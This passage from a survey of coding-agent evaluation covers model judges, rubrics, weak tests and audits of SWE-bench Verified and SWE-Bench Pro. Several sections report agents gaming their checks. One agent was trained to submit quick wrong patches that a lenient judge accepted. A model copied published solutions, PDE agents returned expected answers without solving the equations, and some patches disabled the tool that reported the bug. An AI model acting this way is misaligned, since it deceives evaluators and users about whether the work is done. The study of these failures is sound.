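Evaluators can also give the judge the reference patch. In *PATCHEVAL*, Wei, Zeng and colleagues (2025) asked two models whether patches for security flaws were equivalent to the developers' fixes. The reference patch shows the judge one correct answer, but it exists only for bugs that somebody has already fixed, and the judge may reject a good patch because it looks different from the reference.

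Another option is a rubric, a list of requirements that a correct patch has to meet. In *Towards a Human-in-the-Loop Framework for Reliable Patch Evaluation*, Shi, Wei and colleagues (2025) at Google had a model draft a rubric for each bug from the bug report and the reference patch, and then had engineers correct it. For a program that read a variable before setting it, the rubric required the patch to set the variable, use a particular default value, and make the change in the class definition instead of working around the problem in the test. In *Agentic Rubrics as Contextual Verifiers for SWE Agents*, Raghavendra, Gunjal and colleagues (2026) had an agent explore the repository and write the rubric without seeing the reference patch, so their method also works on bugs that nobody has fixed yet.

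Some judges explore the repository themselves. The judge in *Dockerless* (Zeng, Shi and colleagues, 2026) reads the issue and the reference patch, then writes two to four questions, such as where the fix should take effect or what else might break. For each question, a copy of the model searches the project with read-only commands. The judge then uses the answers to score the agent's patch.

In *SWE-World*, Sun, Song and colleagues (2026) trained a judge that receives the reference patch and the tests' code. It generates a predicted test report and then predicts whether the candidate patch passes.

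The scikit-learn patch accepts `store_cv_values` but ignores it. A judge given only the issue has to notice without help that nothing uses the new argument. The reference patch would show it what is missing, and a rubric could require the classifier to store a result for each penalty strength. A judge that can search the repository could look for other code that uses the argument. A judge given the test's code could predict that the check for a 5 × 1 × 3 array will fail. But all of these judges have to infer from reading how the patch behaves, whereas the harness runs the test.

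### Measuring agreement

Shi and colleagues compared their judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro with the corrected rubrics, with human reviewers on 115 patches. All of the patches had made the failing test pass. Three of the researchers labelled each patch valid or invalid and settled their disagreements by discussion. Their published results imply these counts:

| | Judge accepts | Judge rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
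| Humans say valid | 41 | 3 | 44 |
| Humans say invalid | 22 | 49 | 71 |
| Total | 63 | 52 | 115 |

The usual measures of agreement all come from a table like this one:

- Accuracy is the share of verdicts that are right, (41 + 49) / 115, or 78%.
- Precision is the share of accepted patches that are valid, 41 / 63, or 65%.
- Recall is the share of valid patches that the judge accepts, 41 / 44, or 93%.
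- Cohen's kappa is the agreement beyond what chance would produce. It is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement.

The formula for kappa is

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

where *p<sub>o</sub>* is the observed agreement and *p<sub>e</sub>* is the agreement expected by chance. The humans accepted 38% of the patches and the judge accepted 55%. If their verdicts had nothing to do with each other, they would both accept 21% of the patches and both reject 28%, so *p<sub>e</sub>* is 0.49. Kappa is then (0.78 − 0.49) / (1 − 0.49), or 0.57.

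A judge's accuracy can be misleading when most patches fail. In the study by Wei and colleagues, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 judged patches that three models wrote for 230 security flaws. The judges agreed with the tests 76% to 81% of the time. But only 43 to 52 of each model's patches passed the tests, so a judge that rejected every patch would have agreed with the tests 77% to 81% of the time.

Only about 40% to 51% of the patches that the judges accepted had passed the tests, as calculated from the published totals. The judges also accepted fewer than half of the patches that passed. Wei and colleagues conclude that a judge can be a practical substitute when an approximate answer is enough. That seems too generous, since about half of the judges' approvals were wrong.

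One of the patches was for Grafana, a program for displaying data. The judge approved the patch because it built the database connection more safely. But the patch also called functions from the `url` package, which the file didn't import, so the code didn't compile.

Some judges give a score instead of a verdict, and researchers usually measure these with the AUC ("area under the curve"). The AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen working patch gets a higher score than a randomly chosen failing one, which is 50% for a judge that guesses.

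### How well judges predict test results

Sun and colleagues compared predicted verdicts with real test results on patches for SWE-bench Verified tasks. They tried their own trained judges and two general-purpose models.

| Judge | Accuracy | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-World, 72 billion parameters | 77.0% | 78.0% | 80.7% |
| SWE-World, 32 billion parameters | 75.4% | 77.9% | 77.0% |
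| GLM-4.7 | 76.8% | 76.3% | 83.6% |
| MiniMax-M2.1 | 74.0% | 70.9% | 89.1% |

All four judges were wrong about a quarter of the time, even though the SWE-World judges were given the reference patch and the tests. Special training made little difference to accuracy. Reasoning before the verdict mattered more, raising accuracy from 58% to 71% in a smaller experiment.

The researchers also simulated the output of commands that an agent runs while it works. MiniMax-M2.1 resolved 68.4% of the tasks with real output and 60.2% with the best simulation. Claude Code and Codex lost only about a point when Lin and colleagues stopped them from running code. Simulated output may therefore be worse than none, though the two studies used different models and agents.

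Zeng and colleagues tested judges on 776 patches, half of which passed the tests. They compared their own 9-billion-parameter judge with judges trained by other groups and with much larger models that had no special training and were given the issue, the reference patch and the agent's patch. The table gives the AUC for some of these judges.

| Judge | SWE-bench Verified (500 patches) | Multi-SWE-bench Flash (276 patches) |
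|---|---|---|
| Dockerless | 81.0% | 72.1% |
| GPT-5.4 | 75.9% | 59.5% |
| GLM-5 | 73.2% | 62.5% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 70.7% | 63.9% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 69.4% | 58.5% |
| DeepSWE Verifier (trained) | 66.7% | 62.9% |
| OpenHands Critic (trained) | 48.6% | 52.2% |

Every judge except the last did worse on Multi-SWE-bench Flash, which covers several programming languages. GPT-5.4 was the best untrained judge on Verified, but in some comparisons on Flash its AUC was below 60%, which is close to guessing.

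Exploring the repository accounts for only part of Dockerless's lead. Without any questions to investigate, it scored 78.3% on Verified, already ahead of GPT-5.4. It scored 81.0% with four questions and 79.6% with six. With 500 patches, chance could explain differences this small.

A better definition of "correct" may help a model judge more than extra code to read. When Shi and colleagues gave their judge the reference patch instead of a rubric, its kappa with the human reviewers was 0.39. Kappa was 0.38 with a rubric written by the model and 0.57 after the engineers corrected the rubric. The engineers changed 44 of the 50 drafts, mostly by deleting requirements. Many of the deleted requirements weren't needed for a correct fix, and others only described how the reference patch implemented the fix.

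### One judge, different agents

Even a judge with steady error rates distorts a benchmark score. Let *p* be the agent's resolved rate, *a* the share of working patches that the judge accepts, and *b* the share of failing patches that it accepts. The judge's pass rate is then

$$q = ap + b(1-p) = b + (a-b)p$$

The figures for the larger SWE-World judge imply that it accepts about 81% of patches that pass the tests (*a*) and about 27% of patches that fail them (*b*). At those rates, an agent that resolves 20% of the tasks would score 38%, and one that resolves 90% would score 76%. The judge would rank the two agents correctly but shrink the gap between them from 70 points to 38. An evaluator who knew *a* and *b* could correct for this if both rates were the same for every agent.

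Li found that model judges don't replace the tests. The study used patches for 250 SWE-bench Verified issues, submitted by 35 public configurations of the same basic agent, mini-SWE-agent. Three judges read each patch, and Li compared their verdicts with the recorded test results. The main analysis leaves out a fourth judge, Claude Opus 5.5, because it stopped responding partway through.

| Judge | Failing patches accepted, median agent | Failing patches accepted, lowest and highest agent | Working patches rejected, median agent |
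|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 65.7% | 7.5% and 95.0% | 9.6% |
| GPT-5 mini | 66.0% | 9.5% and 90.0% | 13.1% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 40.0% | 2.0% and 69.0% | 22.2% |

The extremes are uncertain because some agents had few failing patches, but judges clearly accept failing patches more often when they come from stronger agents. Stronger agents fail on different issues from weaker ones, so Li compared failing patches for the same issue. The judges accepted those from the stronger half of the agents 21 to 26 points more often than those from the weaker half.

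The same thing happened with eight configurations of another agent, OpenHands, where the top four and the bottom four differed by 18 to 28 points. This test used the same 250 issues, so it shows that the pattern isn't specific to one scaffold, but not that it holds on other tasks.

A stronger agent's mistakes may look more like correct code. Li tested another explanation, that the agent's confident final message misleads judges. The judges in the main study hadn't seen these messages, and adding them to the prompt changed the acceptance of failing patches by no more than 1.5 points on average.

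Judges also accepted failing patches more often on hard issues. Their acceptance rate for these patches was roughly 40 to 50 percentage points higher when no other agent had solved the issue than when all the others had. A judge that looks reliable on easy tasks could therefore accept far too many failing patches on a harder benchmark.

If a judge's error rates differ between two agents, their scores can differ even when they resolve the same share of tasks. Suppose, with invented numbers, that two agents each resolve 60% of the tasks and a judge accepts 90% of the working patches from both. If it accepts 40% of the first agent's failing patches and 65% of the second's, their scores are 70% and 80%.

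A real comparison in Li's study had a similar result. One configuration of Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a successor with a newer scaffold and a higher effort setting. On the tests, the successor resolved 0.4 points fewer issues, a difference well within chance. GPT-5 mini scored the successor 8.0 points higher than the earlier configuration, and GPT-6 Sol scored it 9.6 points higher. Both of these differences were statistically significant.

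Three judges each assessed 20 such upgrades, for a total of 60 comparisons. In eight, the judge found a significant improvement that the tests didn't show, and in three it missed one that the tests did show. No judge significantly favored the older version when the tests significantly favored the newer one. In six of the eight cases where only the judge found a significant improvement, the newer version also had a small lead in the tests, so the judges were often overconfident about a real trend.

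The judges did better at ranking all 35 agents, putting roughly 85% to 90% of the pairs of agents in the same order as the tests did. But someone deciding whether to release a new version usually needs to compare two close scores. Half of the upgrades in the study changed the resolved rate by less than five points.

Combining judges didn't reduce the error. The average error in the difference between two versions was 3.8 points for a single judge and 4.3 points for a majority vote of all three. When Li reran the judges on 100 of the patches, they gave the same verdicts as before on 86 to 91 of them.

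Some of these apparent errors may be mistakes in the tests. GPT-5.5 was given the reference patch and the tests, but not the verdicts, for a sample of failing patches that most of the judges had accepted. It disagreed with the test result on 23% of them. That share was no higher for patches from stronger agents, so bad tests probably don't explain why judges are more lenient with those agents. However, GPT-5.5 could be wrong in the same ways as the judges, and no human has checked its answers.

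Newer models still have this problem. In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (November 2026), Cuadron and Gupta gave coding agents chains of 20 requests, each building on the code left by the last, and ran hidden tests after every request. They also asked five models, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-6 Astra, to accept or reject finished implementations without knowing who had written them. The models were right 53% of the time, little better than chance.

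That figure isn't directly comparable with the 77% for SWE-World, because the tasks and the code were different. But it fits Li's finding that strong agents' mistakes are hard to spot by reading. The agents that wrote the code often missed the same mistakes because their own tests passed.

A reliable outside verdict did help the agents. When Cuadron and Gupta told them after each failed request that verification had failed, and let them try one repair, the share of chains completed rose from 51% to 59%.

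### Objecting to patches that pass

Tests can be too weak to catch a bad patch, and a judge can reject a patch that passes them. Shi and colleagues had an agent write 20 patches for each of 50 bugs. For 96% of the bugs, at least one patch made the failing test pass. For 80%, at least one patch both passed the test and was judged valid. If the judge was right, using the test alone overstated the agent's success by 16 percentage points.

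The judge rejected 219 of the 504 patches that passed. It rejected about a quarter of these for not dealing with the cause of the bug. For example, some patches turned off the tool that had reported the problem. It rejected others as incomplete or for causing new problems. But 61% of the rejections were for breaking a rule in the rubric, including rules about coding style or memory management. Some of those patches may have fixed the bug in a way the reviewers didn't want.

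The judge was sometimes wrong about basic facts. It rejected five patches partly because it predicted they wouldn't compile, although they had compiled and passed the test. The rubric required listing certain extra files, which these patches didn't need.

Its more common mistake was accepting bad patches. In the sample of 115, it accepted 22 of the 71 that the human reviewers considered invalid and rejected three of the 44 valid ones. If it was equally lenient on the full set, the 80% is too high and the true gap is larger than 16 points.

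The human reviewers weren't entirely reliable either. In an earlier trial, three of them each wrote their own rubrics, and their kappa was only 0.31. Three new reviewers with shared rubrics reached 0.66. Of the judge's 22 false passes, 14 were on patches that the reviewers had initially disagreed about. So part of the difficulty is deciding what counts as a valid fix, and a shared rubric helps both people and models decide.

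Raghavendra and colleagues also looked at patches that passed the tests but scored poorly on a rubric. One was for a crash in Matplotlib that happened when a user saved a figure with a small inset plot. The code needed a renderer, the object that draws the figure, and didn't have one. The patch returned a box of size zero whenever the renderer was missing, which stopped the crash without working out the real size of the box.

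They then had GPT-5 review the rubrics' objections to passing patches on a sample of 100 tasks. It classified 54% of the objections as useful, often because the patch missed the root cause or an unusual case. The other 46% were redundant, too specific or in conflict with the issue. An evaluator who lowered an agent's score for every objection would be wrong nearly half the time, although this estimate relies on GPT-5's classifications.

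A judge and an official score can measure different things. Li also had judges assess customer-service agents on retail tasks. The official score, which checks only the final state of the shop's database, put Claude 3.5 Sonnet nine points ahead of GPT-4o. One judge, GPT-6 Sol, put GPT-4o almost 18 points ahead. The shop's policy forbade agents to use a tool and write to the customer in the same turn. Claude broke this rule in every conversation, and GPT-6 Sol often rejected successful conversations for breaking it. Its verdicts might suit a company that cares about the policy, but they predicted the official score poorly.

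### What judges save

Judging a patch is cheap. Raghavendra and colleagues spent about $0.25 per task to have Claude Sonnet 4.5 write a rubric, and $0.003 to grade each patch. Grading 16 patches for one task cost $0.29, including the rubric. In an experiment by Zhou and colleagues, running an agent once cost an average of $1.59 per task.

A model judge saves the most work by not needing a container, which Badertdinov and colleagues often failed to build. Many private or old projects also have no useful tests, so a judge may be the only automatic way to check their patches.

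A judge saves much less if a container already exists. In training runs by Zeng and colleagues, the judge took about three minutes per patch, longer than running the tests. The agent's own work took much longer than either, at about 38 minutes.

### Choosing between patches

Choosing the best of several patches for one issue is easier for a model judge than scoring a benchmark. A judge that scores every patch too high can still pick a working one, as long as it scores working patches above broken ones.

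Raghavendra and colleagues had two models write 16 patches each for every task in SWE-bench Verified. A judge graded each patch against the rubric's requirements, which had weights from 1 to 3. The patch's score was

$$S = \frac{\sum_i w_i s_i}{\sum_i w_i}$$

where *w<sub>i</sub>* is the weight of a requirement and *s<sub>i</sub>* is 1 if the patch meets it and 0 otherwise. They submitted the patch with the highest score and tested it with the official tests. The table shows how many tasks were resolved this way and with other ways of choosing.

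| How they chose the patch | Qwen3-32B | Qwen3-Coder-30B-A3B |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 22.6% | 39.6% |
| Tests written by Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 33.6% | 49.0% |
| Judge with the issue and patch only | 37.1% | 50.2% |
| Judge with a rubric | 40.6% | 54.2% |
| Always picking a working patch if there is one | 51.4% | 65.6% |

The rubric closed more than half of the gap between a random choice and a perfect one. It also did better than running tests, but a model had written those tests for the purpose, and they were not the developers' tests. When Claude wrote the rubrics without seeing the repository, the share of tasks resolved was 4.0 points lower for the first model and 1.4 points lower for the second.

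Both models are well behind the current best. If judges find strong agents' mistakes harder to spot, a rubric might help those agents less.

Sun and colleagues' SWE-World judge chose among eight patches per task and raised their agent's resolved rate from 55.0% to 68.2%. Two judges from other projects reached only about 59% on the same patches. But the SWE-World judge had the reference patch and the tests, which nobody has for a bug that is still open, so the 68.2% doesn't show how well the method would work on new bugs.

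### Training an agent

Training also depends mainly on comparing attempts at the same task, so a judge can be useful there despite its errors. Zeng and colleagues used Dockerless to choose the best 4,000 of 16,000 recorded agent sessions and trained a small model on them. They then trained the model further with reinforcement learning, once using the judge's scores as rewards and once using real test results. The table gives the resolved rates.

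| Training | SWE-bench Verified | SWE-bench Multilingual | SWE-bench Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.6% | 41.3% | 32.3% |
| 4,000 random sessions | 58.2% | 44.3% | 32.0% |
| 4,000 sessions chosen by the judge | 60.6% | 47.7% | 35.3% |
| The judge's choice, then rewards from the judge | 62.0% | 50.0% | 35.2% |
| The judge's choice, then rewards from tests | 62.4% | 51.3% | 35.7% |

Reinforcement learning worked nearly as well with the judge's rewards as with rewards from real tests, but neither added much, and the gains on Verified and Pro are small enough to be due to chance. Using the judge to choose sessions had a clearer benefit, beating random choice on all three benchmarks.

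The method still needs containers for training, because the judge learns from patches that have already been run against tests. Zeng and colleagues used patches for about 3,700 issues. Once trained, the judge can score patches for projects that have no container.

A weak judge can ruin training. Sun and colleagues trained an agent with rewards from a judge that reasoned before each verdict, and the agent's resolved rate rose from 52% to 55%. When they used a judge that gave verdicts without reasoning, the agent's sessions became much shorter after about 20 training steps because it had learned to submit quick, incorrect patches that the judge accepted.

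## What can passing or failing the tests still get wrong?

A project's tests cover only the cases its developers thought to check, so the resolved rate only approximates how often an agent fixes bugs correctly. Tests can pass an incorrect patch (a false pass) or fail a correct one (a false rejection), and both happen often enough on SWE-bench Verified to matter. Even when a patch is correct and passes, the project's maintainers might still reject it.

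### Wrong patches that pass

One SWE-bench task asks for the curve-fitting function in Seaborn, a Python charting library, to handle missing data. The developers' test uses data in which x and y are missing together. An IBM agent's patch removes missing values from the x and y lists separately, then stops with an error if the lists have different lengths. The patch passes because the lengths match in the developers' test, but the function still fails if a data point lacks only its x value.

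In *UTBoost*, Yu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) found this patch by having GPT-4o write extra tests and checking whether each agent's patch behaved like the reference patch on them. Two of the researchers reviewed the differences by hand. Across SWE-bench Lite and SWE-bench Verified, the team found 36 tasks whose tests were too weak. They also fixed faults in the program that extracts results from the test log. For example, when a Django test's name and result were on separate lines, the program recorded a line of description as the name.

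Together, the new tests and the corrected program exposed 345 wrongly accepted patches, 176 from 44 agents on the Lite leaderboard and 169 from 45 agents on the Verified leaderboard. The average agent lost about four passes on each leaderboard, which lowered its score by roughly 1.3 percentage points on Lite and 0.8 on Verified.

SWE-bench runs only the test files that the developers changed along with their fix, so a patch can pass and still break a feature whose tests are in another file. In *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025) ran all of each project's tests on the 877 patches that three agents had used to pass SWE-bench Verified tasks, and 68 of the patches (7.8%) failed. One of them changed how Django encodes session data, so Django's existing function could no longer decode it.

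The researchers then had a model write tests on which an agent's patch and the reference patch gave different results. It succeeded for 260 patches, or 29.6%. A different result isn't necessarily wrong, so the researchers examined 77 of these patches by hand. They judged 22 wrong and 4 right, and couldn't decide about the other 51 because the issues didn't specify the correct behavior. In one Matplotlib task, the program crashed when a user tried to save a figure object to a file. The agent's patch stops the crash, but a figure loaded back from the file has lost its canvas, the object it draws on. The reference patch keeps the canvas available, but the issue doesn't specify whether it should be.

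Wang and colleagues estimate that about 11% of the passing patches are wrong, which would inflate the three agents' scores by an average of 6.4 points. This estimate counts every undecided patch as correct. If all the undecided patches were wrong, the same calculation would give an error rate of about 31% and an average inflation of about 18 points. The uncertainty comes mostly from vague issues, and more testing can't remove it.

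In the largest study so far, *SWE-ABS*, Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026) collected 11,041 passing patches from the top 30 agents on the Verified leaderboard at the end of 2025. They used GPT-5 to write tests for code around each fix that the existing tests never ran. They also used it to write subtly wrong versions of the reference patch that passed the existing tests, and then to write tests that catch them.

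The strengthened tests rejected 2,184 patches, or 20%. The average score fell from about 74% to 59%, and the top agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%. The researchers read 100 of the rejected patches and judged that 47 had faulty logic and 35 handled the main case but missed an unusual one.

Harder benchmarks can have equally weak tests. On 150 tasks from SWE-Bench Pro, which requires larger changes than Verified, the average score fell by 16.5 points. The researchers chose these 150 from tasks that at least one agent had passed, so the fall over the whole benchmark would be smaller.

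UTBoost's tests rejected only 105 of the same 11,041 patches. SWE-ABS rejected more partly because its method searches for weaknesses more aggressively. But when a model can see the reference patch while writing tests, those tests can also require incidental choices the developers made. Yu and colleagues found such tests in 53 of the 500 tasks and corrected them. If they exclude those tasks instead of correcting the tests, the new tests reject 1,683 patches and the average fall shrinks from 14.6 points to 11.2.

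Even the paper's main example is open to argument. In the task, Django must pass a database password to another program through an environment variable, which can hold only text. The reference patch converts the password to text first. Twenty-five agent patches don't, and they pass the original test because it uses a text password. The new test uses a number instead, and all 25 fail. According to the paper's summary, the issue doesn't mention passwords that aren't text. Reviewers could therefore call the 25 results false passes on the original test or false rejections on the new one, depending on whether they think Django should accept such passwords.

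### Correct patches that fail

Hidden tests are fair only if the agent could have known what they would check for. *Relic* (2026) illustrates this with file formats. If a specification includes JSON support, the evaluator can test it with any valid JSON file, including ones the agent has never seen. But a test that requires YAML when the specification lists only JSON and CSV adds an unpublished requirement.

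Benchmarks built from real projects often add requirements in this way, because the developers wrote their tests to check one particular change. Pylint, a tool for checking Python code, can draw diagrams of a program's classes. In one SWE-bench Verified task, a user asks for the diagrams to show the types the programmer declared. The developers' tests import `get_annotation`, a new helper function from their own solution that the issue never mentions. A patch can make Pylint draw the right diagrams and still fail, because the test file stops with an import error before it checks any diagram.

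OpenAI used this example in its February 2026 audit of SWE-bench Verified, which covered only the 138 tasks that its model o3 had failed to solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task. The audit's best-known figure is that 59.4% of these tasks had serious flaws. That is 82 tasks, or 16.4% of the benchmark's 500.

| Flaw | Share of the 138 audited tasks | Approximate number |
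|---|---|---|
| Tests insist on a particular implementation | 35.5% | 49 |
| Tests check behaviour that the description doesn't mention | 18.8% | 26 |
| Other flaws | 5.1% | 7 |

The second kind of flaw can arise when developers fix several bugs at once. In one SymPy task, the developers fixed three bugs in the same function and tested all three, but the task description covers only one. OpenAI's models often fixed the described bug but failed the tests for the other two.

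The other 362 tasks probably have few tests that reject most correct patches, since o3 solved these tasks consistently. They may well have tests too weak to catch incorrect patches, which an audit of failures wouldn't reveal.

A small number of flawed tasks can account for a large share of a strong agent's failures. The best score on Verified was 80.9% at the time of the audit, which leaves about 95 failures. If none of the 82 flawed tasks had been solvable, they would have made up most of those failures. But models do solve some of them, partly because they remember details of the projects, as OpenAI's contamination probes suggested.

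A correct patch that a test rejects is stronger evidence that the test is unfair than an engineer's opinion is. *Repository-Grounded Rubrics for Execution-Free Evaluation of Coding Agents* (2026) describes a Django task where patches from fifteen agents all failed. Thirteen of them took the same approach, extending the existing error handling to cover one more type of error. The test requires a particular return value that the task description doesn't give.

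*Longtail-SWE* (2026) grades the same patches with both its original tests and repaired ones. One task is to make an Erlang program accept a second type of text string in addition to the one it already accepts. The original tests also required the program to convert the old type into the new one, which nobody had asked for. Three patches by Claude Opus failed for this reason. After the benchmark's builders repaired the tests, all three patches passed unchanged.

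### The SWE-Bench Pro audits

When OpenAI stopped reporting Verified scores, it recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead, but it withdrew that recommendation in July 2026. In *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, OpenAI estimates that about 30% of SWE-Bench Pro's 731 public tasks are broken.

An automated filter flagged 286 tasks, which then went through two separate reviews. In one, AI agents investigated each task and a researcher made the final decision, marking 200 as broken (27.4% of all tasks). In the other, five engineers reviewed each task and marked 249 as broken (34.1%). Neither review covered the tasks that the filter let through, so both could have missed some broken tasks.

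Unlike the 59.4%, the 30% refers to the whole public benchmark. It also combines false passes with false rejections, because it includes tasks whose tests miss part of the requested feature. Such incomplete tests were the main problem for 9.4% of the benchmark according to the engineers, and 4.1% according to the agent-assisted review. In both reviews, subtracting these tasks leaves about 23% to 25% of the benchmark likely to reject correct work because of strict tests or poor descriptions.

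By then, the best model was passing 80.3% of the tasks. If 30% of the tasks were broken, the ones it passed must have included broken tasks making up at least a tenth of the benchmark. Weak tests could explain some of those passes. For the rest, the model would have had to guess the unstated requirements, remember them, or find them somewhere.

*SWE-Bench Pro V2* (October 2026) is an attempt to repair the benchmark. Its developers used agents to look for flaws, and 23 engineers spent 404 hours checking what the agents flagged. The developers repaired 391 tasks and removed 89.

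| Main defect | Tasks repaired or removed | Usual effect |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty grading program or container | 247 | Correct patches fail |
| Tests require something the description doesn't state | 141 | Correct patches fail |
| Tests miss part of the change | 34 | Incomplete patches pass |
| Description gives away part of the solution or tests | 22 | The task is too easy |
| Description contradicts the tests | 15 | Correct patches fail |
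| Other | 21 | Varies |

These 480 tasks are 66% of the benchmark, but the share of wrong verdicts may be smaller. For 223 of the tasks, the developers changed only the grading files, often so that the harness would run fewer unrelated tests. Many of those faults may never have affected a result.

The repairs to the descriptions give better evidence of false rejections. One task asks agents to make Vuls, a security scanner, list the applications on a Mac. For an application whose name Vuls couldn't read, the agents' code followed the description and reported the folder's name, "Sample.app", but the test expected "Sample". No agent had solved the task before the repair, and all five systems solved it once the description said to remove the ".app" ending. The developers report 27 such repairs. Every earlier set-up had failed 18 of those tasks, and all the frontier systems now solve 15.

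Adding details to a description can also make a task too easy. To limit this, the engineers described only the behaviour that the tests check and removed a task if a fair description would have given away the developers' solution. A second engineer, who had not seen the original task or the reference patch, then had to solve each repaired task from the new text.

The trade-off is hardest to avoid when a test calls a function or class by name. *Between Spoilers and Guesswork* (2026) studies what happens when benchmark builders add names from the reference patch to the description. Some names save the agent from guessing what the tests will call, while others reveal how the developers organised their solution. *Longtail-SWE* removed hints of the second kind from 56 of its 202 tasks.

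Some tests would still be unfair even if the agent were given every name it needed. *SWE-sweep* lists tests that require the exact wording of a new error message, and tests that accept (2, 18) but not (2, 18, 1) as the parsed form of version number 2.18.1. A model judge can flag verdicts that look wrong for such reasons, but someone still has to decide whether the judge or the test is right.

### Answers that agents find

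Sometimes the patch is correct and the test is fair, but the agent got the answer from its environment instead of working it out. The resolved rate counts these passes like any others.

*SWE-Bench Pro V2*, which repairs SWE-Bench Pro, found that a frontier model had copied the published solution on 351 of the tasks it solved. In a repeat evaluation with the source blocked, the model solved only 237 of those tasks. The other 114 are worth 15.6 percentage points on the 731-task benchmark. Because the model could solve about two thirds of the copied tasks without copying, evidence of copying doesn't show that a model couldn't have solved the task itself.

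The paper also cites another group's repair of the same benchmark. Blocking leaks in that repair turned 186 of one model's passes into failures and 15 of its failures into passes. The 15 roughly indicate how many verdicts would change between runs anyway, so chance can explain only a small part of the drop. If the model attempted all 731 tasks, its score fell by about 23 percentage points. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the company Artificial Analysis had already dropped SWE-Bench Pro from its rankings after finding that some models copied solutions.

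Agents can still score well under stricter conditions. With the leaks closed and the tasks repaired, Claude Opus 5 resolved 99.4% of *SWE-Bench Pro V2*. The repairs removed many false rejections, which seems to have raised scores more than the restrictions lowered them.

The same problem appears outside bug fixing. *Unmasking shortcut solutions of coding agents on partial differential equations* (2026) had agents write programs to solve equations. The agents passed most of the tasks, but in about a tenth of those passes the program returned the expected answer without solving the equation. When the exact solution was unavailable or they were forbidden to use it, the agents did solve the equations. The researchers conclude that the shortcut is as much a property of the benchmark as of the agent.

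### What a correct pass leaves out

Maintainers often ask for changes to a patch that already fixes the bug, such as keeping it compatible with older code or reporting errors the way the rest of the project does. *SWE-Gate* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) turns requests like these into tests. The researchers took requirements from real code reviews, had a model create bugs in 75 Python projects to which similar requirements would apply, and checked the results by hand. Each of the 303 tasks has one set of tests for the bug and another for the reviewers' requirement.

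In one task, the data library pandas silently accepts a type of data that it can't save in a particular file format. The bug tests check that it raises an error. The reviewers also require the error message to name the unsupported type. A patch with a vaguer message fixes the bug but leaves the user to work out which column caused the error.

The researchers told the agents about the requirement, and the agents still often broke it.

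| Model | Passed the bug tests | Passed both sets of tests |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 74.9% | 52.8% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 66.7% | 42.9% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 61.7% | 39.6% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 9.2% | 4.3% |

Altogether, 221 of the 644 patches that passed the bug tests (34%) broke the reviewers' requirement. When the researchers left the requirement out of the prompt, the published rates imply that 346 of 706 passing patches (49%) broke it. This second setup is closer to an ordinary SWE-bench run, in which the agent has to infer the project's expectations from its code.

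Agents passed the bug tests less often when they were told about the requirement. GPT-5.4-mini's pass rate fell from 71.6% of tasks to 61.7%, and the other models did slightly to somewhat worse. He and colleagues suggest that the extra requirement made the repairs more complicated. They ran each model only once per condition, so some of the difference may be chance.

The agents had the most trouble with requirements that go beyond the immediate bug. When reviewers required a fix to cover related cases as well, the three stronger models did this in 46% to 63% of their passing patches, compared with 74% to 82% when the requirement was to distinguish a missing value from an empty one.

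These figures don't measure the share of all passing patches that maintainers would reject. The researchers kept a task only if a natural fix for the bug could break the requirement, which isn't the case for many real bugs. But they also excluded requests about naming, formatting and documentation, and anything else that a test couldn't check reliably, and a maintainer may reject a patch for those reasons too.

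A resolved rate is also weak evidence of how well an agent would do on work that differs from the benchmark's tasks. According to Epoch AI, the engineers who reviewed SWE-bench Verified thought that someone familiar with the project could fix 39% of the issues in under 15 minutes and another 52% in under an hour. They expected only three of the 500 to take more than four hours. Even a perfect score, with no faulty verdicts, would mainly show that an agent can make small changes in response to a clear description, whereas engineers often have to work out what the problem is first.

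### Do rankings survive better than scores?

Correcting the tests usually changes the agents' scores much more than their ranking. The table shows the effect of several corrections. A rank correlation of 1 means the ranking stayed the same, and 0 means the new ranking has no relation to the old one.

| Correction | Agents or models | Average fall in score | Effect on the order |
|---|---|---|---|
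| All the developers' tests (Wang and colleagues) | 3 | 4.5 points | None |
| UTBoost's extra tests | 30 | 0.7 points | Rank correlation 0.98 |
| SWE-ABS's tests, without the 53 tasks | 30 | 11.2 points | Rank correlation 0.86 |
| SWE-ABS's tests | 30 | 14.6 points | Rank correlation 0.82 |
| Reviewers' requirements (He and colleagues) | 4 | 18.2 points | None |

The formula for the rank correlation gives a sense of how far the agents moved:

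$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

Here *n* is the number of agents and *d<sub>i</sub>* is the number of places agent *i* moved. With 30 agents, a correlation of 0.98 corresponds to a typical move of about two places, and 0.82 to about five. An agent in the top third would usually stay in the top half under the SWE-ABS tests, but its exact position would mean little.

The number of agents that change rank can exaggerate the effect of a small correction. UTBoost's tests changed the ranks of 24 of the 30 agents, though the correlation stayed at 0.98. In the original UTBoost study, 18 of 44 ranks changed on Lite and 11 of 45 on Verified, but no agent on Lite moved more than three places. At the top of Verified, Amazon's agent had led another agent, devlo, by 55.0% to 54.2%. Amazon's agent lost seven passes and devlo lost three, leaving them tied at 53.6%.

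Errors that affect every agent equally lower their scores without changing their ranking. In the SWE-Gate results, each of the three stronger models lost between 22 and 24 points, so the gaps between them hardly changed. When the researchers withheld the requirements, GPT-5.4-mini passed the bug tests on about five more tasks than DeepSeek-V4-Flash, but passed both sets of tests on about five fewer. Their ranking reversed because their scores on the bug tests were so close.

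The top five agents on the Verified leaderboard were similarly close, within 2.4 points of each other. The SWE-ABS tests lowered their scores by 12.0 to 16.6 points. The leader lost the most and fell to fifth, while the second-place agent lost the least and rose to first. A lead of two or three points on the original tests was therefore poor evidence that one agent fixed more bugs than another.

False rejections can also leave the ranking unchanged, if every agent fails the flawed tasks. They change it when some models know the unstated requirement from training and others don't. Copied answers are a greater danger to rankings, because only the agents that copy benefit. One model's 15.6-point loss on SWE-Bench Pro is larger than the 12.2-point gap between the best and worst of the eleven systems on the repaired benchmark.

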